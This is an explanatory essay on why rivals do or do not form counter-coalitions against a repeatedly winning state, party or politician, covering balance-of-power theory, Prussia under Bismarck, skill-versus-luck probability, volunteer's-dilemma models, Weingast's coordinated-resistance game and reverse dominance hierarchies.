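# Counter-coalitions against an actor who keeps winning politically

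## The question and the ideas it rests on

A counter-coalition is an alliance formed to stop or reverse the gains of one leading actor, which may be a state, a party, a faction in a legislature or a single politician. Most writing on such alliances concerns states and draws on the idea of the balance of power, which holds that when one state grows strong enough to endanger the others, they arm or combine until they can hold it in check. Scholars of elections and legislatures face a related problem, since parties that could together outvote a dominant one only sometimes do so.

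Resistance to a repeat winner, an actor who wins far more political contests than its resources would suggest, is harder to explain than resistance to an actor that is simply bigger than everyone else. A middling state that gains territory at every peace conference is a repeat winner, and so is a party with a quarter of the vote that sits in every government. A large empire that beats its small neighbours does not qualify. A repeat winner succeeds through negotiation, elections and alliances, so it depends on the agreement of others, who could withdraw it. Each win creates losers, and after enough wins they will often outweigh the winner and have a reason to combine. But the winner is skilled at making alliances and breaking up those of others, and it can use the same skill to keep the losers apart.

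Between 1864 and 1871, Prussia fought a series of wars that overturned the distribution of power in Europe, yet no coalition formed to check it. Earlier scholars had explained this by the number of great powers or by their domestic politics. In *When Right Makes Might*, Goddard (2008) argues that Prussia kept a coalition from forming largely by appealing to rules and norms that the other great powers already accepted, and by choosing its words to suit each of them. The German Empire that came out of those wars did later face a coalition, when it went to war in 1914 against France, Russia and Britain.

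### Where the idea comes from

The Scottish philosopher David Hume argues in *Of the Balance of Power* (1752) that the ancients understood the balance of power even if they lacked the phrase. In Greece, he writes, "every prevailing power was sure to meet with a confederacy against it", often made up of its former friends. Athens, for example, regularly joined the weaker side once its own power had declined. It supported Thebes against Sparta until the Thebans won their great victory at Leuctra, then immediately sided with the defeated Spartans. The Athenians claimed to be acting from generosity, but Hume thought they were jealous of the victors.

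Hume admits that Rome is an exception to the rule that states combine against a rising power. No general coalition formed against the Romans, though their rapid conquests and open ambition gave every reason to expect one, and they subdued their neighbours one after another. The neighbouring kings Massinissa, Attalus and Prusias even helped Rome expand while pursuing their own quarrels. Hume thought that a simple treaty between Massinissa and Carthage would have kept Rome out of Africa. He added that even in his own century the maxim carried more weight with writers than with rulers. He is best read as recommending that states balance, with Greece as the model, rather than as claiming that they always do.

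His essay also gives another explanation of why dominance ends. He thought very large monarchies decay from within, because their wars move to distant frontiers, the nobility prefers to stay at court, and the army passes to mercenaries with no attachment to the state. He expected the Habsburgs to weaken from their own defects before they could break the defences raised against them. So the fall of a leading power does not by itself prove that a counter-coalition brought it down.

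The best-known modern statement of the idea comes from Kenneth Waltz, the American political scientist who founded neorealism, a theory that explains states' behaviour by the structure of the international system. *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* (Waltz, 1988) begins from anarchy, meaning that no central authority holds a monopoly of legitimate force. Each state must therefore provide for its own security, and the measures that make one state safer usually make others less safe. A weak state may invite attack, but a state that grows too strong is also in danger because others may respond by arming and pooling their efforts. Waltz concludes that "in international politics, success leads to failure." As evidence he cites France under Louis XIV and Napoleon, and Germany under Wilhelm II and Hitler. In each case the country looked as though it might become dangerously strong, and an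 opposing coalition turned it back.

Waltz adds that the leaders of expansionist states kept persuading themselves that skilful diplomacy and clever strategy would let them escape this process. He plainly thought they were deluded, but his four cases cannot settle the point. All four were leading military powers that overreached by force. He also chose them because they had come to look dangerously strong, and a ruler whose diplomacy kept others from taking alarm would be less likely to appear on such a list. Prussia in the 1860s, for example, is missing from it. His theory also sets aside differences between states, including differences in skill, much as a theory of markets sets aside differences between firms. That is a reasonable way to study the pressures on every state, but it leaves open how long an unusually able one can withstand them. Elsewhere in the same essay he allows that,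 where there are several great powers, a skilful expansionist tries to gain without frightening the others into uniting, and that several possible enemies find it hard to unite.

### What rivals react to

A leader's strength, intentions and record of winning are separate things, and rivals may respond to any of them. Writing on the balance of power often does not distinguish between them.

Waltz chiefly means strength when he writes of the excessive accumulation of power. Hume took the same view, holding that a leading state makes enemies however moderately it uses its authority. On this account, a repeat winner should meet little resistance at first, because its resources are by definition modest at that stage, and serious resistance only once its winnings have accumulated.

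The political scientist Stephen Walt gives more weight to threatening intentions. In his account, how threatening a powerful state is depends partly on how aggressive it seems, along with how near it is and its offensive capability. Rivals who think this way will tolerate a strong neighbour that seems content. A clever winner can then hold off opposition by appearing to have limited aims, and Prussia's appeals to shared rules fit this pattern.

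Unusual success might alarm people even when the winner is neither strong nor hostile. Ancient Athens practised ostracism, a vote to exile a citizen for ten years, and Syracuse had a similar custom called petalism. Hume wrote that citizens expelled anyone whose fame or power rose too far above the rest. He attributed this to the same principle, "call it envy or prudence", that raised alliances against leading states. Rivals who respond to an actor's record of winning are hard to reassure, because the results of elections and treaties are public.

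But a record of winning can also attract allies. Napoleon said that his power depended on his victories and would fail unless he kept winning. Schweller (1994), in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, observes that scholars have traditionally expected a rising power to provoke resistance, whereas statesmen have expected it to gather followers. Both expectations have some merit. In 1635 the count-duke of Olivares, chief minister of Spain, feared that success would bring his enemy allies. He predicted that the loss of Milan, Flanders or Germany would bring down the rest of the monarchy piece by piece. Lazare Carnot, who directed the armies of revolutionary France, feared instead that success would make France more enemies. After the French victories of 1794, he warned that taking more territory would only weaken the country and lead to an endless war.

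### What rivals can do

Balancing means opposing a leading actor, either by allying with others against it or by building up one's own strength. When Antigonus, one of Alexander the Great's successors, seemed likely to take over the whole empire, the others allied against him and defeated him at Ipsus.

Bandwagoning means joining the leading or threatening actor instead of opposing it. Philip of Macedon, for example, stayed neutral in the war between Rome and Carthage until he had seen Hannibal's victories, then allied with Hannibal. Scholars disagree about how broadly to define the term. Walt defines it as aligning with the source of danger and looks for it among states under threat. Schweller replies that this describes capitulation, and that many states join the stronger side because they hope to gain by it, as Italy did when it declared war on France in 1940 without being threatened into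 it. Counting only threatened states therefore misses those that join for gain, and a repeat winner with something to share may have many such followers.

Buck-passing means leaving others to oppose the leading actor. When Hitler's army occupied the Rhineland in 1936, the French foreign minister told the British prime minister that this was Britain's chance to take the lead. *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* (Christensen and Snyder 1990) gives two motives for buck-passing. A state may want to avoid burdens that another state might bear, or it may expect to come out relatively stronger if it stands aside while the others wear each other down. Either way, the opposition forms late, and the aggressor has time to deal with its opponents separately.

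The categories sometimes overlap. In 1939 the Soviet Union signed a pact with Nazi Germany, and Schweller asks whether Stalin was bandwagoning to turn an attack elsewhere or passing the buck to France and Britain. He doubts that the two can be told apart when the aim is to divert an attack.

### What it takes to win

In a zero-sum contest, such as one for seats in a parliament of fixed size, whatever one side gains the others lose. Waltz notes that when only two powers compete, each readily treats the other's gain as its own loss and responds promptly. With three or more players, gains and losses still sum to zero, but two players can gain together at the expense of the rest. This gives every player, including the leader, a reason to look for partners.

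A winning coalition is a group large or strong enough to impose its decision. In a chamber of 101 members that decides by simple majority, any 51 members can form one. The political scientist William Riker's size principle is about how large a coalition its members should want.

Partners usually want something in return for their support. A side payment is money, office, territory or a policy concession given to secure that support, as when a prime minister hands a small party the ministry of agriculture. Philip's treaty with the Carthaginians included one. He would help them conquer Italy, and they would then send forces to help him subdue the Greek republics. In a zero-sum contest, side payments come out of the winnings, so a leader who makes many of them keeps less. They may also do little to win support. Schweller reports that Walt studied alliances in the Middle East during the Cold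 War and found that economic and military aid by itself had little effect on which side states chose.

Preponderance means holding more power than all other actors combined, so that no counter-coalition can win. A party with 60 of 100 seats has preponderance in any vote decided by a simple majority. The Greek historian Polybius, whom Hume quotes with approval, praised Hiero of Syracuse for seeing in time the danger that Rome would gain such power. Hiero was an ally of Rome, but he sent help to Carthage when it was in trouble because he judged that its fall would leave Rome free to do as it liked.

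### Contests for shares and contests for survival

These terms apply to states, parties and legislators, but losing means different things to each. Some contests determine only how much each player gets, and all the players return for the next round, but in others players can be eliminated.

Conquest is the clearest contest for survival. Suppose five states have 20 units of strength each, so that any one of them faces a combined 80. If one conquers a neighbour and can use everything it takes, it has 40 against 60, and the three remaining states can still outweigh it if they all combine. If one of the three abstains, the sides are equal. If one joins the conqueror, their side outweighs the other two states by 60 to 40, as the conqueror would alone after a second conquest. Fear and the motive to unite are both strong, but the rivals have very little time, because each defeat removes a possible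 ally and adds its strength to the winner.

Suppose a party with 40 of 100 seats wins ten votes in a row. It still has 40 seats and its opponents still have 60, so the defeated parties can try again at the next vote or the next election. But because a party survives defeat, it may accept a modest share from the winner rather than do the work of building an alliance with people it dislikes.

Individual legislators are even easier to separate. A leader with 45 members in a chamber of 101 needs six more votes from 56 opponents. She can win over the six who ask for the least, then a different six on the next bill. The opposition loses every vote, but few of its members are on the losing side each time. Because the aggrieved members change from bill to bill, their grievances are a poor basis for an alliance. A state usually cannot recruit part of another state's army in this way. It must win over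 the government, which decides whether to commit the whole army.

Some contests in both foreign and domestic politics threaten an actor's survival, and others do not. Governments bargain over tariffs and border districts without risking their existence, while a ruling party may ban its opponents or jail their leaders. States also differ in what they care about. Waltz argues that security is their ultimate concern, but Schweller objects that this holds only for states satisfied with what they have, and that dissatisfied states will take risks for gain. A repeat winner can offer such gains to dissatisfied rivals.

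### The two claims

Two claims about repeat winners are in dispute. The first is that balancing caps dominance, because resistance to an actor grows as it keeps winning, until a counter-coalition stops it short of preponderance. Hume's account of Greek history and the four European cases fit this claim. The second is that superior coalition-building can outpace balancing. An actor that is good enough at finding partners, rewarding them and keeping its opponents apart will gain ground faster than the opponents can combine, and will either reach preponderance or keep its lead for as long as the skill lasts. Rome and Prussia support this claim. The historical frequency of balancing is also contested. Nexon, a political scientist writing on the blog *The Duck of Minerva*, points to mounting evidence that in many international systems balances do not regularly form.

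Both claims could be true in different circumstances. Skill might keep opponents apart for ten years but not for fifty, or succeed in a legislature but fail between states. The evidence is also hard to interpret. If no counter-coalition appears, the rivals may have failed to unite, or the winner may have held back because it expected them to unite. If France had taken Carnot's advice, historians might have found fewer coalitions, but the fear of coalitions would still have limited French power. A fair test has to cover how far the winner got and what it gave up, as well as whether anyone allied against it.

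## When rivals recognise a repeat winner as a threat

Rivals have to take a repeat winner seriously before they will oppose it. An actor who gains by negotiation may be dangerous well before it is strong, so strength alone may not reveal the threat. In *Testing theories of alliance formation* (1988), Walt argues that states ally against whichever state threatens them most, even if another is more powerful. His balance-of-threat theory divides threat into four components: aggregate power (total resources, such as population and industry), geographic proximity, offensive capability (the means to attack rather than only to defend), and perceived intentions.

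The Cold War is Walt's clearest case of states allying against the more threatening power instead of the stronger one. In 1950 the United States produced about 40% of gross world product and the Soviet Union 13.5%, yet western Europe allied with the Americans against the Soviets, who were nearer and looked more hostile. Similarly, in the First World War, Britain, France and Russia had 27.9% of world industrial production against 19.2% for Germany and Austria, so the coalition was the stronger side. Walt thinks they allied because Germany's conduct made it more dangerous than its resources suggested.

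The theory is weakest on perceived intentions. Walt admits that threats are hard to measure, though he thinks power is too. A historian who infers fear from the alliance itself will always find the theory confirmed. Evidence of fear has to come from a separate source, such as what ministers wrote before the alliance existed.

### Where political skill would show

A state that becomes unusually good at finding partners increases its offensive capability, because it can bring three armies to a war where it used to bring one, or leave a victim without allies. Observers who count troops and factories will miss the change, because the state's population and industry stay the same until it has turned some of its agreements into territory. It is also no nearer to anyone. The American think tank Defense Priorities (2024) notes that no single measure of power works for all states, and gives as an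 example the index that the Correlates of War Project, an academic database, compiles. Diplomatic skill would not by itself change any of the index's six indicators, which are military spending, military personnel, energy consumption, iron and steel production, urban population and total population.

People who negotiate well are often good at reassuring others, so the same skill can make an actor more dangerous while making their intentions seem less threatening. This also applies in a legislature, where colleagues can count a leader's seats but can only guess how many of their own members she could win over in a vote.

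Uncertainty about a winner's strength may hamper rivals more than uncertainty about what the winner wants. Savic and Shirkey, in *Uncertainty, Threat, and International Security* (2017), use game theory to study when states balance against a rising power, and conclude that uncertainty about its capabilities is the greater obstacle. A government that knows its opponent's strength can work out how large a response it would need if the opponent proved hostile. It can't do this if it knows only that the opponent is hostile. They cite the treaty on intermediate-range missiles that Reagan and Gorbachev signed in the 1980s. Reagan never trusted Soviet intentions, but the treaty let each side check the other's missiles. Rivals can't inspect a politician's ability to make deals in the same way.

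Savic and Shirkey's main historical case is the response of Britain and France to Germany in the 1930s. They hold that both governments were largely convinced of Hitler's ambitions but unsure how far he had rearmed. Walt says instead that the sluggish response ended once events had cleared up any confusion about Hitler's aims. One decade cannot settle whether a winner gains most by hiding its aims, as Walt's reading implies, or its capabilities, as Savic and Shirkey's does.

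### Telling skill from luck

A long run of victories might seem to give the game away. Some invented numbers show why it often does not. Suppose that ordinary actors win half their contests, that a skilled actor wins 80%, and that one actor in 1,000 is skilled. A win is then 1.6 times as likely to come from a skilled actor as from an ordinary one (0.8 divided by 0.5), so each win multiplies the odds of skill by 1.6. The odds begin at 1 to 999. After fifteen straight wins they are

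1.6^15 ÷ 999 ≈ 1,153 ÷ 999 ≈ 1.15,

which is a probability of about 54%. After ten wins the probability is only 10%, and after twenty it is 92%.

The longest winning streak among many actors can also mislead an observer. An ordinary actor has a 1 in 1,024 chance of winning ten contests in a row. Among 1,000 ordinary actors, the chance that at least one does so by luck is 1 − (1,023 ÷ 1,024)^1,000, or about 62%. Someone who is amazed by the odds against the career of a large country's most successful politician is overlooking how many other politicians there were.

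Even skilled actors rarely win every contest. An actor who wins 80% of the time has only a 3.5% chance of winning fifteen in a row, and each loss multiplies the odds that the actor is skilled by 0.4, which cancels nearly two wins. After a typical record for such an actor, 28 wins in 35 contests, the probability of skill would be 46%. After 32 wins in 40, it would be 69%. If there were two important contests a year, rivals who relied on the record alone would wait nearly two decades before skill became more likely than not.

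All these figures assume independence, meaning that, for an actor of given skill, the result of one contest does not change its chances in the next. Politics often violates this assumption. A party that wins an election gains ministries and patronage that help it fight the next one, and ambitious people join it. Suppose an ordinary actor's chance of winning rises to 65% once it has won, while the skilled actor's stays at 80%. Fifteen straight wins then put the probability of skill at about 3%, compared with 54% under the earlier assumptions. Several wins may also have one cause. Ten bills that the same majority passes in a session are closer to one success than to ten. If rivals instead try harder after each defeat, later wins become harder to get and are better evidence of skill. The probability also depends heavily on the guess about how rare skill is. If one actor in 100 were skilled and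 contests were independent, fifteen straight wins would give 92%.

Rivals can have good reason to oppose a repeat winner even when the winner is probably just lucky. Savic and Shirkey describe balancing as accepting a definite loss now to avoid a larger but uncertain one later. Suppose that opposing the actor would lose rivals a twentieth of what a skilled actor would eventually take, and would prevent the whole of that larger loss. Opposition is then worthwhile once the probability of skill passes 5%, which happens at the ninth straight win. But more than nine in ten actors with such a record would have been lucky, and rivals who treated all of them as a menace would waste effort and make needless enemies. States that fear conquest might accept that harm, but parties that fear losing a few seats probably would not, and they have a reason to wait because each further contest gives them more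 evidence of whether the actor is skilled.

### How a winner can put off alarm

The simplest way to delay alarm is to ask for little at a time. Declarations of modest aims do little to reassure rivals on their own because, as Savic and Shirkey point out, hostile and harmless risers both have reason to make them. Even a sincere government may change its mind or lose office to a more aggressive one. The kind of gain matters more. New fortifications worry neighbours less than a new tank division does, and Britain and France discounted the military value of the Rhineland when Germany occupied it. A party that wants to avoid attention might likewise take the ministry of agriculture and leave the police to another party.

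Rivals may also misread defiance as a sign of large ambitions. In Savic and Shirkey's model, a challenger that mainly wants an advantage over others is easier to deter than one that values the prize for its own sake, because opposition can wipe out the advantage. An actor with large ambitions therefore has good reason to back down when challenged and try again later.

Concessions are another way to test a neighbour. Walt describes how Iran dealt with Soviet pressure in 1946, when Soviet troops stayed in the country after the British and Americans left. The prime minister, Ahmad Qavam, agreed to an oil deal, negotiated with the breakaway republics in Azerbaijan and the Kurdish region, and invited three members of the communist Tudeh Party into his cabinet. By September he had decided that conciliation was not working with Azerbaijan. In October he dismissed the Tudeh ministers, although the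 Americans had promised him very little. Walt suspects that some of the concessions were tactical from the start. Even so, a more accommodating opponent would have given Qavam less reason to change course when he did.

A winner can also stop seeking gains. After 1871 Bismarck took no more territory in Europe, and he knew that others might still combine against him. When a French newspaper said that he suffered from a nightmare of coalitions, he called it "an entirely justified worry for a German minister" (quoted in Mitchell, 2023). A winner who shows this restraint gives up gains that it might have been able to keep.

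A repeat winner may achieve the same delay with less sacrifice by justifying its actions. In 1863 Denmark adopted a constitution that incorporated the duchy of Schleswig, which broke the Treaty of London, as History Today's *Dreadnoughts Without Wheels* recounts. Prussia and Austria invaded the following year. According to the military history site Weapons and Warfare, they insisted that they were defending the treaty and had no German national aim. Goddard's article *When Right Makes Might* identifies three effects of such language. It signalled that Prussia accepted limits, set what she calls a rhetorical trap by framing expansion in a way that left other states no grounds to object, and presented expansion as something Prussia needed to secure its identity.

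Goddard later developed the argument into a book, which several scholars debate in Krebs, Edelstein and colleagues (2020), *Roundtable XI-14*. Goddard argues there that a rising power's justifications work under two conditions. The rising power must be able to speak convincingly to several audiences at once, and the established power must believe that the rules it favours are under attack, which makes it more willing to listen to a newcomer who claims to uphold them. Bismarck met the first condition because he had ties to both the conservative dynasties and the German nationalists, so each could hear what it wanted.

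Carla Norrlof, one of the reviewers, doubts that rhetoric mattered much. When the great powers restrained Prussia in 1848, it was supporting a rebellion in Schleswig against the existing order. In 1863 Denmark upset that order with a new law that all the great powers considered a breach of the treaty. She thinks they responded to what each side had done, and would have done so "whatever the rhetoric". David Edelstein objects instead that leaders who do not want the burdens of a confrontation may use a rising power's assurances as an excuse to avoid one.

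In reply, Goddard agrees that leaders prefer to wait while they are unsure, but argues that rhetoric affects how long they stay unsure. Her example is Japan's invasion of Manchuria in 1931. American leaders had long accepted that Japan had special interests there, and in her account Japan's new talk of building its own order in Asia persuaded them that it was a threat. Norrlof's objection has merit, because comparing two wars that differ in so many ways cannot isolate the effect of language. Russia, for instance, wanted good relations with Prussia and Austria in 1864 because of trouble in Poland. But Norrlof's facts also fit a more modest version of Goddard's claim. Bismarck could use his justification only because Denmark had broken the treaty, and part of his skill lay in exploiting the breach.

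The justification also did not have to convince everybody. *'This here Schleswig-Holstein rumpus'. British public opinion, 1863–1866*, an essay on the vifanord portal, quotes a verse from the magazine *Punch* that gave the invaders' real aim as "a navy to create". Several newspapers named the port of Kiel as the prize. Before the war one liberal member of parliament had called Bismarck a "wretched charlatan", but Feuchtwanger writes in *First triumph* that after the Danish war neither friend nor foe could suppose Bismarck was only a footnote in history. Others could see by then that Bismarck was able, but that was not enough to unite them during Prussia's later wars with Austria and France.

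A winner can also make its record harder to judge. Suppose the actor with fifteen straight wins has spread them over five different fields, such as trade, local elections and court appointments, and different people watch each field. Each group sees three wins and puts the probability that the actor is skilled at about 0.4%, although someone who saw all fifteen would put it at 54%. This stops working once the groups share what they have seen, or a competent newspaper combines the records. Acting through allies works similarly, because they take the credit for some of the wins. Prussia, for example, shared its victory of 1864 with Austria. But an ally who acts for the winner knows what happened and may reveal it, or may decide to keep the gains.

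A repeat winner can also seem less threatening by losing visibly. One defeat after fifteen wins would lower the probability that the winner is skilled from 54% to 32%, and the winner can choose to lose over something it does not want. Careful rivals will give less weight to such defeats, but they may struggle to identify them because a good tactician will complain loudly about each one.

### What rivals can see without detecting skill

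Rivals can recognise an actor as a threat by what it has won, even if they do not know why it keeps winning. A party with a majority can pass its bills whether it won its seats by talent, luck or a favourable electoral system, and an army that holds the mountain passes is dangerous however it got there. Hiding its skill therefore does little for a winner unless it can also hide its gains. States may respond to what a rival holds in this way, and research on Europe has put the level at which a state becomes threatening at about one-third of the great powers' military capabilities.

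Whether rivals get earlier warning from an actor's holdings or from its record of wins and losses depends on how much changes hands in each contest. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the skilled actor starts with 10 of 100 units and that each contest moves one unit. It gains 0.6 units per contest on average and reaches a third of the total after about 39 contests, close to the point at which its record alone would make skill as likely as not. If each contest moves two units, it reaches a third after about 19, well before its record reaches that point. If each moves half a unit, it needs about 78, and a rival who tracks wins and losses will be suspicious much sooner than one who looks only at holdings.

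The two kinds of evidence also support different forecasts. On these assumptions, an actor who has reached a third of the total by luck should gain nothing more on average, whereas a skilled one will keep gaining. Rivals who go only by holdings will oppose both, wasting some effort on the lucky one and overestimating how much time they have to stop the skilled one.

A counter-coalition fails when rivals can't easily see what the winner has gained. Suppose a leader has 20 members of her own in a chamber of 101, and 35 others owe her a favour for a job, a loan or a rescued career. Her published count is 20 votes, but she may be able to command 55. Only she knows the total, since each debtor knows only of their own debt, and her opponents may not learn that she has a majority until she uses it.

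Debts are less reliable than seats, because debtors can refuse to honour them and most favours can be called in only once. This makes a hidden majority less useful, especially on questions the debtors care about. But rivals who cannot see the debts have to judge the winner by the record of wins, where skill is hard to tell from luck. People close to the winner may still notice the debts. Cosimo de' Medici, whose family bank had put many people in his debt, dominated Florence for thirty years from 1434 while seldom holding public office. His enemies had seen the danger and exiled him in 1433, but a friendlier government called him back within about a year.

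## Why rivals are slow to unite, and rules that do it for them

Rivals who agree that a winner is dangerous may still do nothing. Stopping the winner is a public good for them, so they all benefit whether or not they helped. If one neighbour halts an expanding state, the others become safer without losing money or soldiers, so each would prefer someone else to act.

Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, reduces this problem to a simple game. Suppose that stopping the winner is worth b to each of n rivals, and that any one of them could do it alone by giving up c, which is less than b. A rival who acts is sure to get b − c, while one who waits gets b if somebody else acts and nothing if nobody does. Only one rival needs to act, but Diekmann (1993) notes that players usually can't arrange for exactly one to do so without coordination.

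If identical rivals decide separately, each will act only some of the time. In equilibrium, where no rival could do better by changing its own behaviour, acting and waiting must be equally attractive. Let q be the chance that any one rival stays out. Then

b − c = b(1 − q^(n−1)), so q^(n−1) = c/b,

and the chance that nobody acts is q^n = (c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

Suppose the burden of acting, c, is a fifth of the benefit, b. With two rivals, each acts 80% of the time, and the chance that nobody acts is 4%. With ten, each acts only 16% of the time, and the chance that nobody acts is about 17%. Adding more rivals raises that chance further, but never above c/b, which here is 20%. If the burden is four-fifths of the benefit, the chance that nobody acts is 64% with two rivals and 78% with ten. So in this game the size of the burden matters more than the number of rivals. The rivals also gain nothing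 on average by waiting, because each can expect b − c whether it acts or waits.

Experiments support only part of this. People do volunteer less often in larger groups, according to *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025), but most studies have not found that larger groups fail more often. *Let George Do It* likewise observes that large groups that have overcome the problem are easy to find. One possible reason is that helpers often share the burden, so each one who comes forward reduces it for the next. Having many rivals therefore protects a repeat winner less than the formula suggests.

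### When one rival cannot do it alone

When a winner is strong enough to worry all of its rivals, usually no single rival can stop it. In the 101-member chamber where a leader controls 45 votes, her 56 opponents need 51 votes to defeat her, so they can spare only five. *Shared rewarding overcomes defection traps in generalized volunteer's dilemmas* (2013) describes a game of this kind, in which the group needs at least k volunteers to succeed and volunteers lose something even if the effort fails.

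When success requires two or more volunteers, it is an equilibrium for nobody to act, because a lone volunteer would give something up and achieve nothing. Suppose five of ten rivals must act. One rival's action makes a difference only if exactly four of the other nine also act. If they all choose separately and are equally likely to act, the chance of this is at most 26%, so no rival has a reason to act if it means giving up more than 26% of what success is worth. When one volunteer is enough, someone might act as long as it means giving up less than the full value of success.

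Even at a cost of 20%, the result depends on what the rivals expect of each other. If each thinks the others are less than about 33% likely to act, it does best to stay out, and the effort collapses. If each thinks the chance is somewhat higher, joining is worthwhile. Their chance of acting then settles at about 56%, and at least five of them act 77% of the time. The same ten rivals, with the same costs and fears, may therefore have a good chance of success or none. A meeting, a public promise, or a rumour that one of them is about to make a deal with the winner can determine which, if it changes what they expect.

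### Waiting, joining and failing to act

Rivals are also slower to unite when they think they can safely wait. Christensen and Snyder argue that buck-passing is most tempting when governments believe that defence has the advantage in war, because they then expect other states to hold off the aggressor without help, and expect even a victorious aggressor to be exhausted by the fighting. When governments believe that attack has the advantage, they fear that an ally will fall within weeks. They then tend towards the opposite mistake, which Christensen and Snyder call chain-ganging, and tie themselves so closely to their allies that one reckless member can drag the rest into a war.

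Christensen and Snyder take their evidence from the two world wars. Before 1914 most Europeans expected short, decisive wars because recent ones had been like that. After Russia gave France only lukewarm support in the Moroccan crisis of 1911, the French were determined to tighten the alliance, and Raymond Poincaré told the Russian ambassador that if Russia went to war, France would too. By 1938 Europe's leaders had lived through trench warfare, so they thought conquest was slow and that they could stay out of the fighting at first. Christensen and Snyder say both generations had it almost exactly backwards, since defence was strong in 1914 and attack was much stronger by the late 1930s.

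They also reject some simpler explanations for the change. Ideological distrust between France and the Soviet Union can't fully explain it, because republican France had allied with the tsar. The lack of a common border between Germany and the Soviet Union can't either, because Stalin kept passing the buck after September 1939, when they had one. Still, two wars are thin evidence, and *Does Chain-Ganging Cause The Outbreak Of War?* (2011) argues that the logic of chain-ganging is flawed and that it did not cause the First World War. The explanation of the 1930s does not depend on that dispute, and it implies that a repeat winner who gains a little at a time encourages rivals to believe there is still time for someone else to act.

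Rivals can put off confronting a winner as well as leave the task to each other. In the 1930s Britain and France hoped that rearmament would let them face Germany on better terms in 1940 than in 1936 or 1938. Waiting makes sense if the rivals are gaining strength faster than the winner, but they usually aren't when the winner is an actor who wins most contests.

Some rivals would rather join the winner because they can gain a province or a ministry for themselves, whereas everybody shares the benefits of stopping the winner. Schweller adds that joining usually requires little sacrifice, while balancing against the winner requires a lot. He compares states that follow a strong aggressor for a share of the spoils to jackals following a lion. An alliance against the winner can offer its members safety, but it often has no spoils to share until it has won.

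Powell, a political scientist who applied game theory to international relations, examines the choice between balancing against an attacker, joining it and waiting in his book *In the Shadow of Power*. In an example with invented numbers, an attacker has 45 units of strength, its victim 30 and an onlooker 25. The winners divide everything in proportion to their strength, and if the onlooker waits, it must later fight whoever survives. If each side's chance of winning equals its share of the strength in the fight, the onlooker can expect to end up with 25 units whatever it does, so it might as well put off the damage of fighting and hope that the survivor leaves it alone.

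Now suppose size counts for more, so that the odds of winning depend on the square of each side's strength. Waiting becomes the worst choice, with an expected 10 units, because the survivor will be three times as strong as the onlooker. Helping the victim gives 27 and joining the attacker gives 30, but the onlooker gets its 30 only if the attacker divides the spoils fairly. If the partners' shares depend on who would win a fight between them, joining the attacker gives 20 and helping the victim gives 25. An onlooker therefore has to judge how a partner will behave after the victory, and a reputation for keeping bargains makes a repeat winner a more attractive partner.

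All these choices assume a government that can decide and act as one. Schweller's later book *Unanswered Threats* (2006) is about underbalancing, in which a state responds too weakly to a threat or not at all. He blames four domestic conditions. Leaders are less willing to act when they disagree about whether there is a threat or what to do about it, or when they are split into hostile factions. They find it harder to raise money and men when society is deeply divided or the government fears losing office. France between the wars is one of his main examples, since many French conservatives feared the left at home more than they feared Germany. Underbalancing can look like buck-passing from outside, but a new ally would not fix it. A party could underbalance in the same way if its moderates would rather see the repeat winner stay in office than share power with their own radicals.

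### Rulers who wrong one group at a time

In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997), the political scientist Barry Weingast examines a similar failure within a country. He argues that officials respect citizens' rights out of self-interest, when citizens would otherwise act together against them. Acting together is hard because officials can treat citizens differently, so that some gain from the abuse of others.

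Cason and Mui (2012) assign payoffs to his game in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*. A ruler faces two groups. If he wrongs one of them, it loses 6 units, of which he collects 3 and the other 3 are wasted. He can give 1 of his 3 units to the other group for its support. His move fails only if both groups challenge him, and a group that challenges him loses something even if the challenge succeeds. If the game is played only once, the favoured group does best not to challenge him. The victim knows this, so it doesn't challenge him either. If the ruler tries to rob both groups at once, each has a reason to resist as long as the other does.

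Weingast's solution requires the game to be repeated and both groups to follow the same rule. Each group challenges any abuse, whoever the victim is, as long as the other group has always done so. If either group ever fails to challenge, the ruler robs both from then on and neither resists. This threat gives the favoured group a selfish reason to help the victim, because keeping quiet would gain it 1 unit in this round but make it a victim in every later one. With Cason and Mui's payoffs, the threat is sufficient if the groups value the next round at more than a quarter of the present one.

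For this to work, both groups must agree on what counts as an abuse. Weingast applies the idea to England's Glorious Revolution. The Tories had supported the crown while it acted against the Whigs, but when James II turned on the Tories too, the two parties combined to remove him. The settlement of 1689 listed things a monarch must not do, which gave both parties the same test for when to resist. Myerson argues more generally that political institutions can rest on focal points, which are solutions that people choose because each expects the others to choose them. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, similarly treat law as a way to coordinate punishment by many separate people.

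Weingast's solution doesn't account for a ruler who switches sides. If the favoured group defends the victim, the ruler can favour the old victim and rob the group that resisted. Cason and Mui tested this with 378 students, who played the game repeatedly under several conditions. Among the eight-round games that the leader came to dominate, nine began with him robbing one player and only the favoured player resisting. In eight of those nine, he then turned on the player who had resisted. When both players resisted, he turned on the favoured one in 10 of 13 games. In the first ten rounds, joint resistance defeated 69% of attempts to rob both players. Leaders learned to avoid such attempts, and after that more than 95% of all abuses had a single victim.

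Repeated play reduced the abuse, but leaders still tried to divide the players at least half the time. Favoured players became significantly more likely to resist when the experimenters shuffled the players' labels every round, so that the leader could not tell who had resisted. In another version, the two players could privately message each other about what they intended to do. This cut the abuse substantially, and the favoured player's message mattered most, because the victim already had a strong reason to resist. In an earlier experiment with new partners each round, Cason and Mui found that messages raised the share of rounds without any abuse from 7% to between 25% and 37%.

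Cason and Mui (2015), in *Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game*, found the same rates of abuse and resistance whether an individual student or a team made each decision. This matters because governments and parties are groups, and students who decide alone may be a poor guide to them. A more serious limitation than testing individuals is that the game has only two potential resisters, and both always see what the leader does. Real rivals are often more numerous and have to find each other first.

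### Rules that make resistance cheap

Many small societies have customs that restrain anyone who tries to dominate the others. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm called this a reverse dominance hierarchy, because the rank and file dominate their would-be leaders. In a 1993 article, he drew on reports from 48 small societies and found that members deliberately kept ambitious people in check by criticising and mocking them, ignoring their orders, removing them as leaders, moving away from them or, in extreme cases, killing them.

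The milder methods involve almost no effort or risk. When a !Kung hunter in the Kalahari brings down a large animal, the others all complain about how thin it is. They have told anthropologists that they do this to keep successful hunters from becoming arrogant. Killing a bully is far more dangerous, since his relatives may take revenge. Some groups avoided this by having one of his own relatives kill him, which also settled who had to act.

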